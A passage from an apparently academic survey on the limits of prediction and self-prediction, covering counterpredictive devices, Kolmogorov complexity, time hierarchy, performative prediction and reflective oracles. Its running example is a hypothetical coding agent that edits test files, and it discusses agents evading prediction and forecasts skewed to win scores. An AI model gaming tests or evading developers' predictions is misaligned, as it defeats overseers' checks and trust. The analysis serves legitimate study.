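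Lewis and Richardson's reply works against an avoider who must calculate the prediction, but not against a device that simply receives it, because reversing a signal takes almost no calculation. Ismael (2019) points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that more information, time or computing power does not help a predictor that must reveal its prediction to the device. However fast the prediction arrives, it comes causally before the device's response. The predictor also cannot escape by foreseeing the reversal and reversing its own answer. As Lewis and Richardson themselves say in a note, only the prediction it finally gives counts, however often it changes its answer.

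### What explains the impossibility

Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers revived the debate in 2010 by distinguishing embedded from external predictors. An embedded predictor, such as one of Wolpert's devices, is part of the world it predicts, while an external predictor would observe the world from outside without affecting it. Takács reports that Rummens and Cuypers grant the embedded predictor unlimited knowledge and computing power and find that it still fails, which suggests that a lack of knowledge is not the cause.

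Let A be the colour that the device lights and P the colour that the embedded predictor announces. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws fix both. The laws of that world do not fix an external predictor's forecast, so the external predictor can set its forecast equal to A. If the embedded predictor is going to announce "red", the external one foresees both the announcement and the green lamp that follows. The embedded predictor's forecast is P itself, so it is right only if P = A, but the device is wired to make A the opposite of P.

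This also reveals a gap in Scriven's proof. Complete information about the world may well imply what the avoider will do, and an external observer could infer it. Scriven shows at most that a predictor can't infer it correctly if the avoider can repeat the predictor's reasoning.

An external predictor can also fail if announcing its prediction affects the system it is predicting. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, imagines a miniature world of five dominoes in a row, with the first about to topple. A person outside this world must predict whether the last domino will fall, and must announce the answer by placing a heavy block in one of two slots. Placing it in the slot that props up the last domino means "it will fall", and placing it in the slot that lets the domino fall means "it will stand". The person knows every law of this world and its entire starting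 state, but still cannot give a correct answer.

Stated without the word "prediction", the instruction is to make a propped domino fall or an unpropped one stay up. The laws allow neither, so Syrakos concludes that the person has been given an impossible task and is not failing to find something out.

Ismael notes that people who forecast tides or guess the winner of an Oscar can almost entirely ignore the effects of their own predictions, whereas the forecasts of pollsters and investors can change what voters and markets do. All of these forecasters are embedded in the world they predict. Together with the dominoes, this is strong evidence that the problem depends on how the prediction affects the predicted event, not on whether the predictor is inside that world.

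Several philosophers have nevertheless looked for something that an embedded predictor cannot know. Ismael (2019) argues that it can never have enough information about the past to calculate the future. Determinism allows that calculation only from the total state of the world. A list of events is not enough, however long, because something not on the list might intervene, and nobody inside the world can establish that the list is complete. The difficulty is easier to see in relativity, where no signal travels faster than light. A predictor looking an hour ahead cannot know of a flash happening now half a light-hour away, although its light will arrive within the hour. Information that guarantees a future event therefore never reaches an embedded predictor early enough for anyone to use it to prevent the event.

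This may explain why no embedded predictor is infallible, but it does not explain why the lamps are so hard to predict. An ordinary technician can say which lamp will light after someone else enters a prediction, but not when the technician has to enter it. Distant flashes do not explain this difference. Dorst makes a similar point against explanations that appeal to measurement error. A designer can make the green lamp light whenever a lever is anywhere within a certain range, so that small errors do not make the outcome unpredictable.

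The second half of Ismael's account is better. Announcing the prediction helps cause the outcome, so to predict the lamp, the predictor must first predict its own prediction. Once it has done this, it has a reason to change that prediction. Ismael calls this interference.

In *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016), Ismael had offered a different explanation, based on what a law of nature is. Dorst defends it, although Ismael has since abandoned it. On the Humean view, named after David Hume, the laws summarize everything that happens in the history of the universe. Ismael compares a law to the property of being a tragedy, which belongs to *Hamlet* as a whole and doesn't drive the plot. The summary includes what the device will do tomorrow, so nothing in place today completely fixes the laws, and a predictor with such a device in its future cannot yet know them. On the rival view, the laws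 already exist and govern what comes next. Dorst argues that only the Humean view explains why the predictor and the device cannot coexist.

Syrakos replies that laws which depend on future decisions amount to indeterminism. The dominoes raise another difficulty, because their laws are few and fully known, yet the task is still impossible. The Humean view may imply ignorance of the laws, but the paradox arises even without that ignorance.

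According to Takács, Victor Gijsbers (2021) holds that the unpredictability follows from Turing's theorem on the halting problem rather than from physical interaction. The best argument for this is that the two constructions are closely alike. The lamp device does the opposite of what is announced, just as *contrary* does the opposite of what *predict* outputs. Syrakos objects that the halting theorem concerns what a system will *ever* do, whereas the paradox concerns which lamp will light at a known time. Anyone can find the state of a deterministic program after a trillion steps by running it for a trillion steps.

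The objection applies to the halting theorem but not to the diagonal argument behind it. *Contrary* always finishes, and *predict* is still wrong about it. The program and the device both reverse the prediction made about them, which requires nothing uncomputable. Ismael uses the same point against Lloyd's argument that people feel free because they cannot compute their own decisions in advance. Solving the halting problem would not help them predict their decisions, because they could still see the result and decide otherwise.

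Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, doubt that the impossibility needs a special explanation. In their everyday example, a speaker claims to predict correctly that you will have eggs tomorrow, and adds that because you have heard this, you will choose not to. The claim is incoherent, though it involves neither an oracle nor deterministic laws. A being that received reports from the future, without calculating anything, would face the same problem.

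Dorst grants that there may be nothing more to say, but thinks an explanation is worth looking for, just as mathematicians who have proved a theorem often look for another proof that shows why it is true. The impossibility also seems stranger from the predictor's own position, since a future event apparently prevents it from knowing something now. But the predictor can still know how the device is wired, and that green will follow if it enters "red". It just can't enter a colour that will match. Syrakos and Garrett and Joaquin seem right that this is enough to dissolve the puzzle.

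If so, the paradox has little bearing on free will. Ismael used it in 2016 to argue that people are free to defy any prediction they hear, even in a deterministic world. Syrakos agrees that people can defy such predictions but observes that a box with two lamps can do the same. He would like libertarian free will to be real, but he finds no support in the paradox for it or for the view that free will is compatible with determinism.

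None of these explanations rules out a correct prediction that never reaches the predicted system. If a developer expects the coding agent to edit the test files and writes this in a log that the agent cannot open, the paradox gives no reason to think the developer is wrong. Scriven's avoider is not really an exception, because the avoider learns the prediction by working it out. A prediction is therefore hidden only if the predicted system can neither read it nor work it out in time to use it.

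### When predictor and predicted are one system

Takács thinks Rummens and Cuypers overlooked systems that predict themselves. They treat announcing the prediction as an extra step that a predictor could skip. A system that predicts itself seems unable to skip this step, because it learns the prediction by making it.

In Syrakos's example, a computer in a sealed room simulates everything there, including itself, to predict whether the last domino will be standing at noon. At 11:59 its mechanical arm will place the block according to that prediction, under the same perverse rule as before. The simulation advances moment by moment to 11:59. The next step depends on where the arm will put the block, which depends on the prediction for noon, which the computer hasn't made yet.

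The computer might instead assume an outcome and simulate what follows. If it assumes the domino will fall, the simulated arm props it up and it stands. If it assumes the domino will stand, the arm leaves it unpropped and it falls. If each result becomes the next assumption, the results alternate forever. Solving for every moment at once doesn't help either, because no history of the room satisfies both the rule and the laws.

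Only part of this trouble comes from the perverse rule. Suppose the computer placed the block so as to make its prediction come true. The moment-by-moment simulation would still stall at 11:59, for the same reason as before. But the method of assumptions would succeed at the first attempt: assuming a fall leads the arm to leave the domino unpropped, and it falls. Assuming that it stands works equally well. So learning its own prediction does not by itself make a system wrong. (Syrakos also argues that no computer has enough memory to simulate itself in full detail, but that is a limit of size and would apply under any rule.)

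In a review of Syrakos's paper, Dzhafarov disagrees with its main point and describes a demon that tries to predict whether it will move or stay put in exactly one hour. The demon knows that it can go against any answer it reaches, so it falls into what Dzhafarov calls "predictive paralysis". But a demon that can go against its answer may not be disposed to. If it had decided to stay put and had no wish to surprise itself, it could correctly predict that it would stay.

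Ismael builds an account of decision on cases of this kind. If a machine is asked "What answer are you about to display?", whatever it displays is correct. Similarly, whatever a person decides is the true answer to "What will I decide?" Others may find the decision hard to predict, but the person making it has no evidence to weigh about which answer is true and can choose on other grounds, such as preference. Ismael therefore treats a decision as a kind of self-fulfilling prediction. But the coding agent that does whatever it has said about the test files is accurate in this way even if it knew nothing about its own habits.

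To test whether a system knew what it would do, someone has to keep the prediction from the part of the system that acts. A person can do this by forgetting. If a man writes down in January what he expects to be doing in June, then loses the note and forgets what it said, he has predicted himself without letting the prediction influence him. The separation is easier with a language model, because a developer can ask for the prediction in one conversation and assign the task in another, to a copy that never sees the first. This blocks the path that Wani and colleagues identified, by which a forecast reaches something that can change the result.

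Hiding the prediction from the acting copy doesn't fully block the route that Scriven described. The acting copy has the same weights as the copy that made the prediction, so it may reach much the same answer by asking itself the same question. Lewis and Richardson's point about computing time has little force here, because the prediction was a short answer, not a full simulation, and repeating it takes almost no computation. The acting copy would still need a reason to contradict the answer, and most systems have none. But a developer who suspects that an agent wants to evade prediction has to consider what the agent could work out about the forecast, as well as what it can read.

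## The view that size and computing time set the limit

On the third view, prediction fails when the predictor is too small or too slow for its subject. Even if a developer keeps a forecast in a log that the agent can't open, the developer still has to compute it. The agent may have hundreds of billions of weights, and the developer would like to predict it with something small that needs little compute. The theorems behind this view reuse the diagonal argument, but they also account for the programs' length and number of steps.

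### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. The string "01" repeated a thousand times has 2,000 digits but low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The shortest program that prints the results of 2,000 coin tosses usually has to contain the whole string. The definition extends to infinite sequences and to functions, so the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. All the results below therefore hold only up to a constant.

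*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) explains why most strings have no short description. There are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. *How Many Strings Are Easy to Predict?* (Kalnishkan, Vovk and Vyugin, 2005) proves a similar result for prediction. It compares an ideal predictor, which would need infinite computing time, with the strategy of giving 0 and 1 equal odds every time. Under a standard logarithmic score, the ideal predictor does better by ten bits or more on at most one string in 1,024. But the paper points out that people are especially interested in the few predictable strings. A coding agent's output is nothing like a series of coin tosses, so we can infer little about the agent's predictability from the rarity of predictable strings.

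### Why a universal predictor must be large

Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method that learns to predict every computable sequence, but no computer can carry it out. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a computable method could come close, and in particular whether a short program could learn to predict every fairly simple sequence. In Legg's setting, the predictor sees the digits one at a time and guesses the next, with unlimited time, memory and data. It has learned a sequence if it is always right from some point on, even if nobody can tell when it has reached that point.

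Even under these generous conditions, every predictor has a sequence on which it is wrong every time. Write p(x) for the predictor's guess after it has seen the digits x. The first three digits of the bad sequence are:

- x₁ = 1 − p(nothing)
- x₂ = 1 − p(x₁)
- x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂)

Suppose the predictor first guesses 0 and after that always guesses that the last digit will repeat. Its first guess makes x₁ 1. It then guesses 1, so x₂ is 0, and then guesses 0, so x₃ is 1. The sequence continues 101010…, and the predictor never gets a digit right, even though the sequence is very simple.

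A program can generate the bad sequence by running the predictor and reversing each guess. This program needs only a few more instructions than the predictor, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity above n, so the predictor must have a complexity of at least about n. Random guessing doesn't help, because the program can estimate the predictor's probabilities and output whichever digit the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor then does no better than a coin toss.

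Predictors close to this minimum size exist. Legg's predictor runs every program of up to n bits and follows a program whose output matches the digits seen so far. Some programs stop producing digits, and waiting for them could take forever, so Legg builds in a number h, the count of these programs that never stop producing digits. To predict the next digit, the predictor waits until h programs have produced enough output, then follows the first one that matches. Eventually only the h endless programs get that far, and the predictor settles on the right sequence. Since h is less than 2^(n+1), storing it takes about n bits plus a term that grows like the logarithm of n. For n = 1,000, the total is about 1,021 bits plus a fixed amount of code.

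The proof gives no way of finding h. Legg also shows that, beyond some value of n, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular program learns all sequences of complexity up to n, even if it does. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one and then print the predictor that the proof was about. The search program would need only a fixed amount of code, plus about log n bits to specify n. The predictor it printed would therefore have a complexity of about log n, but the theorem requires about n. Legg estimates that this limit takes effect when n is around 1,000.

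### What a small predictor can do

The same paper also shows that a trivial predictor can learn some sequences of arbitrarily high complexity. For example, a random string of a million binary digits followed by zeros forever has a complexity of about a million bits. A program that always guesses 0 learns this sequence, because it gets about half of the first million digits wrong and all the later ones right. The same is true however long the random string is. More sophisticated small predictors can learn less trivial patterns, such as a long random string that repeats forever.

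So the theorem rules out a small universal predictor, but a small predictor of a particular agent may still exist. Suppose the coding agent edits the test files whenever a test has failed twice. A one-line rule then predicts when it will edit them, even if the edits themselves are long and hard to foresee. How complex the predictor must be depends on the behaviour it predicts, which may be far simpler than the agent.

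Some individual sequences do require a large predictor. To construct such a sequence, Legg imagines a predictor that runs all the valid predictors shorter than n bits and always copies the guess of whichever has made the fewest errors so far. Each digit of the sequence is the opposite of this combined predictor's guess, so at every digit the most successful short predictor makes another error. Because there are only finitely many short predictors, all of them keep making errors forever, and none learns the sequence. The sequence has a complexity of only about n.

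However, these sequences are extremely hard to compute. Legg proves that a single small predictor learns every sequence for which some program produces the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. After n digits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, discards those that don't match the digits seen so far, and uses the first that remains to predict the next digit. A small predictor is therefore enough for any agent that people could keep running on a fixed input, because nobody can wait 2ⁿ steps for the nth digit when n is large.

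The small predictor instead needs enormous amounts of data and time. It doesn't try the program that generates the sequence until it has seen at least as many digits as that program has bits. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits. The time requirement is even larger. After only 100 digits, the predictor has about 2^101 programs to run for 2^101 steps each, or roughly 6 × 10^60 steps in all. Legg adds that a version of the original theorem returns if the measure of complexity includes computing time as well as program length, since reversing a digit takes almost no time. A small predictor can therefore be universal only if it computes for a long time.

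### Predicting programs faster than they run

In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which is that computers can solve strictly more problems if they have more time. For example, some problems can be solved in about n² × (log n)² steps, where n is the length of the input, but not in about n² steps. Unlike the halting theorem, this theorem applies to programs that always finish, and it limits how fast any general method can predict them.

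Lloyd uses this theorem to extend the argument about deciders, the systems that answer yes or no to numbered problems, to decisions with a deadline. Each decider has T steps, where T may grow with the length of the problem, and silence at the deadline counts as "no". The deciders are numbered too. If some method could find any decider's answer to any problem within T steps, we could use it to build a new decider that, given problem k, finds decider k's answer to problem k and gives the opposite. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so the new decider also meets the deadline and has a number of its own, g. On problem g, it must give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. Therefore, no method can find every decider's answer to every problem within the deadline.

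A slower method can. It runs each decider for T steps, counts the steps, and records the result. The contradiction doesn't arise, because a decider that ran this method and reversed the result would miss the deadline, and the table would simply record "no" for it. Counting the steps makes the method somewhat slower than the deciders themselves. Lewis and Richardson argued that a predictor and an avoider who each need to outlast the other can't both finish, and here the same contest has a definite winner, the side with more time. (The extra time is no use if the predictor has to hand its answer to a counterpredictive device.)

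A system predicting itself has no extra computing time to draw on. Lloyd concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself", and that this is why people don't know their decisions before they make them. Lloyd also claims that predicting our decisions takes others, on average, at least as much computation as we use to make them. The proof doesn't support this claim about the average, because it shows only that any general method must be slow for some decisions.

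Lloyd's lunch orders are a counterexample. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, Lloyd would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. Lloyd's wife knew the order in advance without reproducing any of the deliberation, and Lloyd could presumably have predicted it too by remembering previous visits. A coding agent could likewise predict from its past record that it will edit the test files, in far less time than writing the patch would take.

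The theorem counts steps rather than seconds, so a developer could still predict a program's result before it finishes by running the same program on a faster computer. The theorem also doesn't rule out reducing the number of steps by a constant factor. Zwirn and Delahaye cite a result that a suitable Turing machine can do the work of another in, for example, a tenth of the steps, plus the time it takes to read the input. (The new machine uses a larger alphabet, so it handles several of the old symbols at once.) They also show that no redesign can speed up a universal machine, which can run any program, by a factor of more than roughly the square of the logarithm of the input's length.

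The theorem also applies only to methods that must handle infinitely many cases. For any single question with a finite answer, the fastest program is one that just prints the answer. Each particular decision therefore has a fast program that predicts it, and the difficulty is in finding that program beforehand.

### Shortcuts and step-by-step simulation

Whether a system can be predicted faster than it runs depends on whether there is a shortcut for calculating its behaviour. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, give the example of a gas planet, whose orbit Kepler's laws describe well. An astronomer can use them to calculate where the planet will be in a hundred years without working out its position on any day in between or considering its molecules.

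Other systems seem to allow neither saving. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram called them computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what such a system does at step n is to go through all the steps before it. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) states that "there is no formula that directly gives step n". Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that change together according to a fixed rule. He conjectured that most systems have no shortcut.

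It can be hard to tell by looking whether a system can be predicted without simulating every step. Take a row of cells in which a cell is on at the next step exactly when its two neighbours now differ. The pattern soon becomes intricate, and a simulation of 1,024 steps has to update thousands of cells repeatedly. But after two steps, a cell is on exactly when the cells two places to its left and right originally differed, because its own original state enters the calculation twice and cancels out. By the same reasoning, the distance doubles each time the number of steps doubles, so a cell's state after 1,024 steps can be found by comparing the original states of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right.

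*Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) distinguishes between a shortcut that doesn't exist and one that nobody knows. A recent result in computer science shows why the distinction matters. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve Boolean satisfiability problems grows exponentially in the worst case (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Solving such a problem means determining whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Many other claims that no fast method exists depended on the hypothesis. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted it, and reported that the proof checker Lean had verified a version of the result.

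The new method has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it is no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. A shortcut can therefore exist in theory and still save no time on any problem anyone will ever face. The time hierarchy theorem is more secure than the hypothesis was, because it is proved without any conjecture about what shortcuts exist.

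Even defining irreducibility is difficult. Suppose a program computes a slightly altered version of every state of a system and corrects the alteration only at the end. It never passes through the system's actual states, but it takes no shortcut either. Zwirn and Delahaye give a formal definition that allows for such detours, and prove that no program can compute the nth state of an irreducible system faster than a simulation can. Krumm and Müller say it is unclear how many functions satisfy this definition.

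Krumm and Müller ask what a prediction must contain, however long it takes. In their example, a computer simulates everything in a scanned home to predict what John, a cook, will make for breakfast. John sometimes makes an omelette with maple syrup in memory of his late Canadian wife. They ask whether a computer that predicts the omelette must have something in its calculation that corresponds to John's thoughts about her. They conjecture that any machine able to reproduce the output of every program must, for most programs, use some form of step-by-step simulation. They show that standard textbook designs work this way, but they could not prove the general claim. If it held for trained models, a perfect predictor would have to contain something very like the agent, and running a copy would be the obvious way to get one. But the conjecture covers only machines that can reproduce any program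 exactly, not narrower predictors such as Lloyd's wife, who predicted one thing about one person without needing to simulate him.

### From worst cases to trained models

All these theorems concern the worst case, and a trained model may be far from it. A model's size puts only an upper limit on the complexity of its behaviour. The weights and the code that runs them together form one program that produces the behaviour, but a much shorter program might behave in the same way, or in nearly the same way on the tasks a developer cares about. Nobody can settle this by calculation, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary string or function. A developer can find a short description that works, but generally can't prove that no shorter one exists.

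*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote twenty years after his paper on prediction, considers how AI might develop beyond human level. In discussing whether anyone can predict what a superintelligent system could do, it argues that impossibility results of this kind hold exactly but may be "quite vacuous" in practice. Perfect chess would require a search too large for any computer, yet programs play extremely well by using heuristics. A practical limit would have to concern problems that have no good approximate solution, and much less is known about those. The same applies to predicting an agent. A developer who can foresee 99 unsafe patches out of 100 has a useful predictor, and the theorems about exact prediction don't establish whether this is possible.

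Genewein and colleagues warn that, for many problems, finding an approximation and running it may be the only way to learn how good an approximation can be. They recommend starting with experiments and using theory as a supplement. Their best example is scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of smaller models to predict how larger ones will perform. Scaling laws have worked very well within a family of models, but have failed in some other settings. They also predict overall performance, so they only indirectly support the hope of predicting what an agent will do in a particular case.

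Regular behaviour in the past can also mislead. A sequence that begins with a million zeros may continue with anything, and a predictor that always guesses 0 will have a perfect record until the sequence changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that when an AI learns that something in its environment has changed, but not exactly how, its earlier behaviour doesn't determine what it will do, because in the worst case it could interpret the change in any way. If someone tells the coding agent that the rules for test files are different now, without giving the new rules, a long record of its work under the old ones doesn't guarantee what it will do next. A larger or faster predictor with the same record would be no better off, because it would still lack information about how the agent will interpret the change.

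## The view that self-prediction is possible if it need not be certain

The lamp device defeats a forecaster who must answer "red" or "green". A forecaster who may answer with a probability has more options, and one of them may be accurate. Wolpert's two devices, each right about the other about 98 per cent of the time, suggest that much is possible when certainty isn't required. Economists, logicians and computer scientists have gone further and constructed forecasts, and even complete reasoners, that can stay accurate about themselves.

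### Forecasts that survive publication

Suppose a developer tells the coding agent that it will edit the test files with probability p, and the agent then edits them with probability f(p). The prediction is true if f(p) = p. Such a p is a fixed point of prediction, meaning a prediction that remains true after the predicted system learns of it. If the agent tends to act contrary to the prediction, so that f(p) = 1 − p, a prediction of 0.9 makes the probability of an edit 0.1, but a prediction of 0.5 is true.

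Some contrary agents have no fixed point. Suppose the agent edits the files whenever p, the forecast probability that it will do so, is below 0.5. A forecast below 0.5 makes the edit certain, and a forecast of 0.5 or more rules it out, so every forecast is false. This happens because the actual probability of an edit jumps from 1 to 0 at the threshold. If the agent instead tossed a fair coin on hearing exactly 0.5, that forecast would be true. A probabilistic forecast of such an agent can therefore be true only if the agent's behaviour also involves chance, at least at the threshold.

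Economists met the same problem in published forecasts. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any authoritative forecast would change the activity it described. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied with a proof that a forecaster can allow for the change. Herbert Simon proved the same point that year for election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. Both proofs require the outcome to vary continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, give the argument for a single number between 0 and 1. Let f(p) be the outcome when the forecast is p, so that the forecast is correct when f(p) = p. Since f(p) − p is continuous, at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, it must equal 0 for some p. Brouwer's fixed-point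 theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

The cosmologist John Barrow objected in 1998 that Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to discrete things such as choices. He is right about a yes-or-no forecast of a single choice, as the lamps show. The objection matters much less for vote shares in a large electorate, and not at all for a probability that varies smoothly with the forecast. But Jordan found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

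Finding a true forecast, where one exists, takes more knowledge than ordinary forecasting does. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. Suppose the coding agent would edit the test files with probability 0.8 if it heard no forecast, and with probability f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p if it heard a forecast of p. The true forecast is 0.5. If the agent gave forecasts half as much weight, f(p) would be 0.8 − 0.3p and the true forecast would be about 0.62. A developer who knew only how the agent behaves when it hears no forecast would announce 0.8 and be wrong in both cases.

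Trial and error sometimes finds a correct forecast. With f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, announcing 0.8 leads to edits 32 per cent of the time. Announcing 0.32 then leads to edits 61 per cent of the time, and the next results are about 44 and 54 per cent, approaching 50. With f(p) = 1 − p, the same procedure alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, although a forecast of 0.5 would have been correct from the start. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem is about whether a correct forecast exists. Their *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) corrects a critic who took it to be about a series of failed forecasts that converges. A forecaster who knows f can find the correct forecast by solving f(p) = p, without publishing any failed ones.

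In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning, where a model's predictions can alter the data on which developers train its replacement. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ how sharply the loss (the penalty for errors) curves upwards around its minimum, and β how strongly the data affect the slope of the loss. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.6 in the coding example with squared errors as the loss. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a wide class of methods that learn as they go also converge to stability. The gap between their total loss and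 that of the best fixed model in hindsight need only grow more slowly than the number of rounds. However, a stable model isn't necessarily a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken it to an echo chamber, since the data it produces never favour another model, even though another might have a smaller loss once in use.

There may also be several true forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers consider the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. In this example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all true. Repeated revision would move a forecast of 50 per cent down to 10, and a forecast of 70 up to 90. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of the three true forecasts, though the choice would matter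 a great deal to depositors.

A forecaster who wants a good score may give a false forecast if the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose the coding agent tends to do what it forecasts, so that when it forecasts an edit with probability p, it edits the files with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. Its penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an edit as 1 and no edit as 0. Normally, a forecaster minimises its expected penalty under this rule by reporting the probability it believes. Here the only true forecast is 0.6, with an expected penalty of 0.24. But if the agent forecasts 1, its chance of editing rises to 0.8, which makes it easier to predict and reduces the expected penalty to 0.20, even though the forecast is false.

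Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. For yes-or-no events, they can design scoring rules that bring it arbitrarily close to a fixed point, provided the forecast's influence on the event is bounded. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Methods that treat the latest data as given, such as repeated retraining, do lead to fixed points or close to them. So if a developer trains a model to predict itself, the training method affects whether the model learns to report its behaviour or to change it.

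### Reflective oracles

Fixed points become harder to find when two agents predict each other. In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code and predict each other correctly. No pair of choices is consistent, because whichever player was about to lose would have foreseen it and switched. If both players try to predict each other by running the other's code, neither simulation ever ends.

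In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) remove the contradiction by letting programs toss coins and consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about such programs. A question consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a number p. The oracle must answer 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if that probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random, with any odds.

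The oracle compares a probability with a threshold but doesn't report the probability itself. If it did, a program could query its own probability of outputting 1, then output 1 if the reported number was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. No report would be true, just as no forecast was true for the coding agent with a sharp threshold.

A program can still query the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 exceeds 0.5, then output the opposite of the result. This is *contrary* with the oracle in place of *predict*. Let q be the probability that the oracle returns 1, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 0.5, then 1 − q would be above 0.5, so the oracle would always have to return 1, making q equal to 1. If q were above 0.5, the oracle would always have to return 0, making q equal to 0. So q must be 0.5. This is consistent because the program's probability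 of outputting 1 is then exactly 0.5, and the oracle may return a random result at that threshold.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can satisfy the rules for all questions at once. Their proof uses an extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to functions that can take a range of values at some points. At the threshold, the rules let the oracle answer 1 with any probability from 0 to 1, and this range fills the gap in the contrary agent's behaviour.

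An agent can make decisions by consulting the oracle. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, and the agent values these sums at 1 and 0.75. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 0.5. The formula adds 1 to the advantage of action 1 over action 0 and halves the result, so the probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when action 1 is better. Here it does not, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0.

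The program that calculates the payoffs can describe a whole world, including other agents that consult the same oracle. Because these agents are ordinary parts of the world, the theory needs no separate list of players. No agent's simulation runs forever, because each agent deliberates by asking the oracle a question. Such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, for example, both players choose heads half the time. Every Nash equilibrium also corresponds to some reflective oracle.

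However, no program can serve as the oracle in general. One version of the theory also covers programs that may never finish. If asked whether a program prints "yes" with probability above 0.5, that version's oracle would do everything claimed for *predict*, which no program can do. But if the programs ask only questions from one finite list, and each asks a limited number of them, any method for finding Nash equilibria will find suitable answers.

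*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some, but not all, reflective oracles are limit-computable. A program can produce guesses that eventually settle on such an oracle's answers, but nobody can tell when they have settled. The paper also describes the assumption that all players use the same oracle as hard to justify. That assumption is important because many games have several equilibria, and the shared oracle coordinates the players on one of them.

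### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the oracle with an algorithm that a computer could run, though very slowly. The algorithm handles uncertainty about logical facts, which are settled by calculation rather than observation, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow such uncertainty. It requires at least as much confidence in every consequence of a statement as in the statement itself, so anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic would have to be certain of every digit of π.

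The algorithm gives each sentence of a formal language a probability and revises it daily, while a separate process slowly lists theorems. The probability acts as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Imaginary traders buy and sell at these prices, each following a rule that a computer can carry out in polynomial time. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 30 cents for large n, a trader could keep selling them at a profit, since only about one in ten would pay out. The price must therefore approach 10 cents unless some fast method can predict the digits.

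Each day, the algorithm checks how the traders would respond to possible prices and picks prices at which they can gain almost nothing. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the price. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would create the same gap as the contrary agent.

The formal language can also describe the algorithm itself, including in sentences designed to contradict their own prices, such as "The price of this sentence on day n will be below 80 cents." If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy. If it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and traders would sell. With a new sentence of this kind each day, the prices converge on 80 cents, so closely that no fast method can tell which side of 80 cents a given price will fall on.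 The share of these sentences that have been true so far keeps returning to about 80 per cent.

The algorithm gives a good probability estimate for the sentence but does not determine whether it is true. Someone with enough computing power can determine that afterwards by calculating the day's price precisely. The correct forecast for the agent with f(p) = 1 − p has the same weakness, because it is 1/2 and so no more useful than a coin toss.

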